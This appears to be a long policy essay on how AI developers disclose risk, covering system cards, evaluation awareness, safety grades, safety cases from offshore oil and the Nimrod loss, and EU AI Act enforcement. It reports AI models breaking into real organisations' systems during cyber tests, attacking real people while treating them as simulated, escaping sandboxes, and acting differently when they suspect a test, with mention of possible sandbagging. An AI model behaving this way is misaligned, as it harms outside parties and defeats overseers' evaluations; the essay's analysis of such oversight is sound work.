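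The last column of the table moves in the opposite direction, and Mythos 5 had both the worst test result and the most reassuring rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model first gave the risk as "low" in its summary, but the company corrected this to "very low" on 25 June. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such incidents and explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access when they were actually connected. By 1 September, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the rating had risen to "low" after incident disclosures.

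The sandbox figure and the rating are consistent. The figure describes how one model behaved in one test, while the rating is Anthropic's opinion about catastrophic harm, and the company had grown less confident. But a reader who saw only the November headline would think things had simply improved.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

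The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found the same thing. In 96% of runs of one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work. The institute had just published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

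The 96% figure refers to the model considering that it might be in a test, which is different from concluding that it is in one. Neither shows that the model changed its behaviour. The 3.1% figure comes from a different test.

In the automated audits described in Anthropic's card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts met the threshold, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being observed. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or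 even of whether it made the model behave better or worse.

The 3.1% figure is too low if models behave better when they think someone is watching, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a comparison by OpenAI researchers of how six of the company's models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested far more often there. How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's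 *How we measure alignment* adds that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so a test can rank models usefully even when its percentages are off.

That offers only some support for the comparison between 3.1% and 39%, because the newer model was also more suspicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

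The dispute arose from an incident in July, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the AISI test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. On that view, the 39% is firm evidence of a problem in Mythos 5, while the 3.1% is weaker evidence that the problem has gone, because a model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well that may not apply elsewhere.

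Anthropic could split the 3.1% according to whether the model suspected a test, but this might not help much. If Mythos 5.2 was suspicious in 96% of 1,800 scenarios, only 72 would remain, and at the same escape rate the expected number of escapes among them would be about two, which is too few to learn much from. Evidence from real use would help more, and Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the model's internal workings.

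### Whether a reader can use the account

*Science as an open enterprise* (Royal Society, 2012) sets out four conditions that published data should meet for openness to be useful. People must be able to find the data (accessible), understand it (intelligible), judge how far to rely on it and on whoever produced it (assessable), and use it for their own purposes (usable). The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who served on the report's working group, had made a related argument in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She held that the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it, rather than to trust more. Publishing more information does not achieve this if readers cannot tell which claims are reliable, and it can make things worse by giving readers more material than they can sort.

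Anyone can download the Mythos 5.2 card, but the full account is spread across several documents. Much of the reasoning behind "low" is in the August report. Mowshowitz points out that in the card Anthropic concluded it had not yet reached its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, but the next day it disclosed in an updated filing for investors that it had. The two statements are compatible because the framework applies to acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects, and the filing relied on what it expected from future models. But someone who read only the card would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had not reached the threshold.

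Readers can understand the sandbox figure with a page of explanation, but the "low" rating means little to anyone who has not followed the claims behind it.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on dangerous capabilities and then decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but he wants to know what result would have changed the company's mind. Without knowing that, a reader can't tell whether a model passed comfortably or barely.

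Whether the account is usable depends on the reader. A business can learn from the card that escapes can happen, which is useful when deciding how closely to supervise an AI agent. A researcher would need the scenarios to repeat the test, but publishing them could help future models recognise it. A voter who wonders whether Anthropic should be building such models at all has only a single word of Anthropic's choosing to go on.

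### Choosing between experts

Most readers will have to rely on someone else's judgement, and the experts disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who cannot follow the technical arguments could have good reason to believe one expert over another. He identified five kinds of evidence: how well each side argues, how many other experts agree, what qualified judges think of each expert, what interests each has, and how often each has been right before.

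A novice can partly assess a dispute between experts. Goldman thought that a layperson could notice whether one expert keeps answering the other's objections, even without understanding the details. cheema's question about the effect of evaluation awareness is simple enough for anyone to see whether Anthropic answers it in the next card.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems. AISI, METR and a firm called Frontier Design all tested the model before release, but Goldman warned that a second opinion adds little if it merely repeats the first. Mowshowitz got the impression from METR's account that METR had been able to run few tests of its own, and one of METR's findings only repeated Anthropic's report of better results on research tasks. Anthropic also had a financial interest in the rating, because it was about to sell shares to the public. The rating could still be right,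 but this is a reason to give more weight to testers with no stake in the result.

Goldman thought track records especially promising because a novice can sometimes check a prediction after the event without understanding how the expert made it. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. A rating of catastrophic risk is much harder to check. If no catastrophe follows, "very low", "low" and even "moderate" could all still be right. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" can also count against the company, because it had been too confident in June, or in its favor, because it publicly revised its view within three months.

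### Letter grades

Some organisations read the documents for the public and publish a grade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. It gathers evidence from public sources and sends the companies a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, and the institute averages the grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, the highest of the eight companies' grades. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five were in the D range.

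The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies only on what they disclose. It awards a point for each of 100 indicators a company satisfies, covering matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

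A high transparency score doesn't show that a model is safe, because companies earn points for disclosing both good and bad news. The AI Safety Index is meant to measure safety, but its overall grades hide large differences between categories. Anthropic got a C+ overall, yet no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. Company-wide grades also hide differences between models. Anthropic's grade predates Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and a single grade for the company couldn't have shown that one left its sandbox twelve times as often as the other. The graders also rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so their assessments have many of the same gaps as the system cards.

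The best-known evidence that grades work comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade based on their latest hygiene inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. People often cite their study to argue for giving the public simple information and letting it choose.

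Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed the health result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Using more hospital data and separate records of reported illnesses, they found that the fall in admissions did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before grading began, so illness was bound to drop as the outbreak faded. They also found the same apparent benefit in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The reanalysis does not settle whether grades made kitchens cleaner, but it removes the best evidence that they reduced hospital admissions.

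Restaurants are a much easier case than frontier AI. The inspectors went into the kitchens, whereas the people who grade AI companies work mostly from documents. Hospitals also counted the patients, which let Ho and colleagues discover the mistake sixteen years later. Nobody has a comparable count of the harms that an AI safety grade is supposed to prevent, and there may never be one for the worst harms.

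## Safety cases: from offshore oil to frontier AI

A reader who doubts a "low" rating in a system card cannot make the developer defend it. Regulators in several British industries, by contrast, require a company to argue in a safety case that its plant or machine is safe enough, and can withhold permission to operate until they accept the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted them only after a disaster.

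### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988 a leak of oil or gas on Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, led to an explosion and fire that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in his report of November 1990, and the government immediately accepted them all (Barrell, 1992). The first was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018). Cullen also wanted a single body to regulate offshore safety, and the job went to a new division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

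The older rules had mostly prescribed measures. According to the trade magazine Offshore Engineer, an operator can do what such rules list and then stop, having "fulfilled" its duty, even if its platform still has a danger that nobody thought of when writing the rules. Mansfield (1992) called the new approach goal-setting, because the law would state what operators had to achieve and leave them to show how they would do it. The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE, and it became an offence to run an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted. Operators finished putting the system in place in November 1995, as HSE's Mike Baily (1996) wrote in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*.

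Charles Woolfson criticized the safety case approach in Times Higher Education, arguing that the offshore oil industry used the language of "modern goal-setting" to resist any rule with a specific target, and so kept wide discretion.

An HSE inspector reading a safety case doesn't need detailed rules to ask whether the operator has overlooked a hazard or whether the evidence supports each claim. Deciding whether the operator has done enough is harder, and Britain has a general test for that.

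### As low as reasonably practicable

Operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They may stop only when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Suppose a platform has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 40 people, and a blast wall would halve that chance. The wall would prevent an average of 0.02 deaths a year (40 × 0.0005), or half a death over the 25 years the platform will operate. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the wall is worth £1 million. A wall that cost £1.5 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator would probably have to build it, because £1.5 million is more than the benefit but not grossly more. If the wall cost £30 million, the operator could reasonably refuse. The law sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit,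 so the operator has to justify its refusal and the regulator has to judge the justification.

ALARP is difficult to apply to the worst dangers of frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem, but it isn't clear how. If the possible harm has no limit, no cost is disproportionate to reducing it, and a developer could never justify its decision to stop adding safeguards. Even if the developer chose a finite figure for the harm, it would need to know how much each safeguard reduced the probability, which nobody can measure well. ALARP is still useful for AI because it requires the company to explain why it did not do more.

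### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the loss. The safety case had taken nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

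Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years, the people writing the case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the work as form-filling. In his view, a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident (Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces the passage). Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but it could not rule out a dormant fault that might one day start a fire.

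In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed what had gone wrong with military safety cases more generally. They were long and obscure, the ministry routinely outsourced them to industry, the people who operated the equipment had too little say, and auditors checked only the process. He called the result "paper safety".

The review made 84 recommendations. One was to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger, and to make them short, easy to understand and written in-house. Another led to an independent regulator for military aviation, which began work in April 2010. The regulator reports that the government accepted 80 of the recommendations but rejected the new name (UK MAA, 2014).

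### A worked example for an AI model

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists what a safety case for an AI model needs: an argument, evidence for it, a stated scope, and a conclusion about outcomes. The last requirement matters most, because a developer could follow a good process, such as testing the model with the best methods, and still release something dangerous.

The most detailed published example is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which sets out how to argue that a model cannot add much to the danger of cyberattacks. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. A simplified version, with invented scores, would go like this.

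The developer claims that its model creates no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks. It picks the easiest dangerous case, in which the model lets someone with no hacking skill find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer reasons that if the model can't provide that much help, it is unlikely to enable anything worse. Nobody can test this on a real power station, so the developer uses hacking exercises instead. Apprentices using only internet search solve 40% of them, while novices using the model solve 15%. The developer also says its testers got the model's best performance, and concludes that the model cannot bring a novice up to an apprentice's level.

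A reviewer can accept the scores and still reject the conclusion, because every step depends on an assumption.

| Step | What a reviewer would ask | Could a non-specialist official ask it? |
|---|---|---|
| The novice is the easiest dangerous case | Who drew up the list of possible attacks? Did a national cybersecurity agency, which may know of secret methods, check it? | Yes |
| The exercises stand in for real attacks | Who chose them, and did that person already know the model did badly at them? Do the scores predict success against real systems? | The first question, yes. The second needs a security expert |
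| The apprentices' score is the right bar | How many apprentices were there, and did they try as hard as a real attacker would? | Yes |
| 15% is the best that novices can do with the model | Did testers use the best tools, prompts and extra training? Could the model have failed on purpose? | Only in general terms, though anyone can ask whether an outsider read the transcripts |
| The developer will catch attacks of a new kind after release | Who can withdraw the model, and how fast? What if people have already downloaded it? | Yes |

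An official without technical training could therefore ask most of these questions. Judging the answers is harder, but some have flaws that a non-specialist can see. For example, in a follow-up letter about Anthropic's cybersecurity test incidents, a US Representative's office compared dates (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The first incident happened in April 2026, and Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office concluded that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the problem.

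Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is sound. For example, commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model fails, or a hostile state may have better data than the evaluators for training the model to hack. The template is weaker on new kinds of attack. Feakins and colleagues object that it gives evidence for its claim about these attacks, mainly plans for monitoring and responding, but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

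### When "it can't" stops working

Goemans and colleagues chose this kind of argument in 2024 because it was the simplest and developers then largely relied on it. The argument depends on the model scoring low on the exercises. Once a model does well, the developer can no longer use them to rule out danger, even though a high score doesn't prove that the model could carry out a real attack. OpenAI was in roughly this position with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as highly capable at hacking because it could not rule this out.

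Anthropic had a similar problem in February 2026 when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they were no longer informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR examined in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

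Five of the 16 employees at first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one participant had never directly answered the question.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to show this. Its other grounds for agreeing included its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. The evidence from public use became available only after release, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

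Developers now rely more on two other arguments, which Goemans and colleagues call control and trustworthiness. A control argument is that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even if it could do harm. Both appear in the reasoning behind Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment. But the older argument, from inability, is still in use. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 claims that the model has no dangerous goals and that it is unable to undermine the tests that looked for them. The second claim is about inability, and it too will weaken as models improve.

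Control arguments also need accurate evidence about the safeguards. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

### Who writes safety cases, and who requires them

Anthropic has published the most reports of this kind. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released a pilot report on the danger of sabotage by its models. In 2026 the company published further reports on individual models and began a series of broader Risk Reports. The reports aren't always labelled safety cases, but they argue from evidence to a conclusion about risk.

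Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now says that developers should make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold of dangerous capability. Earlier versions specified levels of safeguards in advance and, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) explains, committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. It recommends strong arguments to the whole industry but commits to making them itself only in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

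The policy does not specify what makes an argument strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about this and thinks third parties should ideally decide. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Mowshowitz therefore concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the central principle is trust.

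Anthropic can also change what it has to prove. One of its thresholds used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop new biological or chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said in August that its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

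Other companies have published less material of this kind. Feakins and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's safety framework also includes safety cases. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), mainly internal committees reviewed risk decisions at Google DeepMind and OpenAI that year.

Britain's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024 and helped write several templates, including the one for cyberattacks. Britain makes it an offence to run an oil platform without an accepted safety case, but it does not require one for a frontier model. In September 2026 the government was only "exploring" narrower measures on AI, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. California requires a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and the European Union's model reports come closer to a safety case. None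 of these arrangements gives a regulator a power like HSE's to keep an installation shut until the regulator accepts its safety case.

### Arguing towards a conclusion

Whoever writes a safety case knows from the start what it should conclude, and may be tempted to look only for support. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases partly for their effect on how people reason, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence from the first design decisions until the system is retired. They think the problem with most AI safety cases is that developers write them at the end. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of the engineering decisions behind it, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence.

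Anthropic's record gives Greenblatt's worry some support. Anthropic told employees in the opening line of its Opus 4.6 survey that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and in the key table it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording could have encouraged reassuring answers.

Anthropic disclosed a more serious failure in August 2026. For eleven months, its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and had produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February Risk Report, written during that period, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its assessment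 of the risk in February from very low to low. As with the Nimrod, the report missed an existing hazard, and careful reasoning about the other hazards could not make up for that.

One remedy is to assign someone to attack the argument. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic published an internal review and an outside one by METR alongside the report. Such reviews can catch errors. In 2026, METR's questions exposed the misleading summary of the staff survey, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. METR published a second review that took the expected changes into account, but METR (2026) advises people to read the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. Someone who read only the second would see the repaired argument and might think it had always been sound.

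The challenger needs to be independent, though. Anthropic had the power to veto publication of METR's review but didn't use it, and METR wants to limit that power to redactions in future. For the August report, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have demanded an outside review but didn't. Anthropic instead had Mythos 5 review the report with access to internal messages and code. In 24 minutes the model produced three criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but did not rewrite the report to address them. A Claude model also has an obvious conflict of interest in reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude, which is acknowledged in the review.

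The July version of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a report omits important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic and its own oversight bodies decide whether a report meets those conditions.

### How sure is sure enough?

Goemans and colleagues admit that their template treats each claim as either true or false. They suggest giving each one a probability and carrying those probabilities through the argument. An argument made of individually convincing steps can be much weaker than it looks. If the worked example rests on five claims, and a reviewer is 90% confident in each and treats them as independent, the chance that all five are true is only 59% (0.9⁵). The model might be harmless even if one claim is false, so 59% isn't the chance that it is safe.

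The calculation would mislead if the numbers were guesses. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical limit on overall risk because it would make current methods look more rigorous than they are. A reviewer could still use rough probabilities to find the weakest claim and ask for better evidence for it, without treating the final figure as a measurement.

### Reviewers who know less than the authors

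A regulator can misjudge a safety case because it has less information or expertise than the developer. More access would help with information, and auditors of frontier developers have begun to negotiate for it, but the regulator would still need expertise. METR is expert in testing AI models, but it did not closely examine Anthropic's claim that automated AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. After Piper Alpha, Britain gave offshore oil its own specialist inspectors. A regulator of frontier AI would need specialists in several fields, and it would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

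An explicit list of defeaters would reduce the difficulty, because checking whether the developer has answered each item is easier than finding the weaknesses from scratch. But developers can list only the weaknesses they have noticed. The contractors' platforms would not have been on Anthropic's list in February. METR's most useful objection to the Opus 4.6 argument also concerned a gap. Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but not whether AI might speed up research dramatically while humans still chose its direction. A regulator would therefore do better to have outsiders add to the list, and to settle before testing begins which results would defeat the argument. The developer would then find it harder to explain away a bad result.

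## The European Union's first information requests

The European Union comes closer than California to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, though they don't need approval before releasing a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that don't answer its questions about how they did this. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month.

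### Duties with open terms

Article 53 of the Act applies to almost every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. These companies must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain their models' abilities and limits to businesses that build on them, and adopt a copyright policy. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes as risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act can cover Claude models that California's law does not. The developer must evaluate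 the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity.

The Act doesn't set a figure for any of these terms. In July 2025 the Commission filled one gap with a template for the training-data summary. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the template as a common minimum. European standards may eventually define other terms. Until then, the developer interprets them first, and the AI Office can disagree. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

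### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

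Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It also writes a Model Report for each model, normally before release. The report must justify the claim that the model's risks are "acceptable", describe the safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. That last requirement partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic's readers cannot tell what result would have changed the company's conclusion, although only the AI Office is sure to see the conditions. The developer must attach any reports by independent outside evaluators or explain why there are none.

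The developer also sets the criteria for "acceptable" risk. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers where these suit the danger, but the developer chooses the thresholds and has to defend them. The Code is more demanding on "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept, so a company couldn't meet that standard just by matching its competitors.

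Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. California usually allows 15 days.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show that it complies by other adequate means. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that, in its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests for information.

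The distinction between the Code and the law is already slightly unclear. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, told reporters that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts to test them (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Article 55 requires testing but doesn't mention outside experts. The requirement to use them is in the Code, which allows exceptions. Meta could argue that it never accepted this requirement, and the Commission could reply that testing without outside experts no longer reflects the state of the art.

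### From a question to a fine

The Commission's lightest formal power is to request documents and information. *Article 92* of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to grant this kind of access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model in May, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no such offer. The Commission can now demand as much access as a developer's own employees have, including to source code and model weights. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also let it require the developer to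 switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing.

The AI Office can appoint outside experts for an evaluation, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement guards against conflicts of interest, but it may also rule out some of the best candidates, because people often learn to test frontier models by working for the companies that make them.

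If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply or add safeguards. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. In an emergency the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement. Unlike the operator of a British oil platform, a developer in the EU can put a model on the market unless the regulator intervenes.

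*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a company, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's main duties begin, 3% would be $15 million, or 15 times California's maximum for a single violation. Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion.

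### Two sets of questions

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm has seen the AI Office's supervision at first hand and the 29th was a Saturday. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen wrote that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

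One set of requests concerned safety and security. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission asked how developers protect their models and the buildings that house them, including against theft by other AI systems. It also asked what access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

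The other set concerned copyright and training data. Companies must publish summaries of their training data by the time they put a model on the EU market, but have until August 2027 for models that were already there in August 2025. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no published summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. It assessed five from other developers, mostly open-source projects, and judged four of them good enough, so the leading companies could hardly claim that the task was too difficult.

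The safety and copyright requests together probably went to more than 30 companies. According to the news service MLex, a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and training, and in October Virkkunen put the numbers at about ten for safety and 20 for copyright (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq and Nemko Digital, however, report that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies.

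Virkkunen also told TVN24 that the Commission had enclosed guidance on how companies should carry out outside evaluations. The Act doesn't define "state of the art", so this guidance could become the closest thing to a definition. Developers will probably treat it as one, since the AI Office will judge their replies.

### "Simple" does not mean optional

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The Act uses the term "simple request" in a part that covers AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. The AI Office supervises such a product if one company made both it and the underlying model. Legislators added *Article 75a* to the Act in July 2026. Under that article, as it appears in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, but if it does answer, it must not mislead.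 To compel an answer, the AI Office has to issue the request as a formal decision, which the company can challenge in court.

Under the AI Act's rules for models, a provider "shall supply the information requested" (*Article 91*, European Commission edition). Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request as well as for answering it badly.

| Type of request | Must the company answer? | What can lead to a fine | Maximum fine |
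|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request about an AI system | No | An incorrect or misleading answer | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Request by decision about an AI system | Yes | An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Any request about a general-purpose model under Article 91 | Yes | No answer, or an incorrect, incomplete or misleading one | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

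Christoph gives the 1% limit for requests about models too, but Article 101 applies the 3% limit to them.

The title could still cause trouble. The Commission hasn't published the letters, and if it told companies in them that replying was optional, a company fined for not replying could fairly complain that the Commission had misled it. But dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) describes the requests as binding, and Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered.

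### The second round

The August requests came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Virkkunen confirmed in October that both companies had received requests, as had several Chinese firms. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, asking how many there had been, which models were involved, and whether any had happened in Europe.

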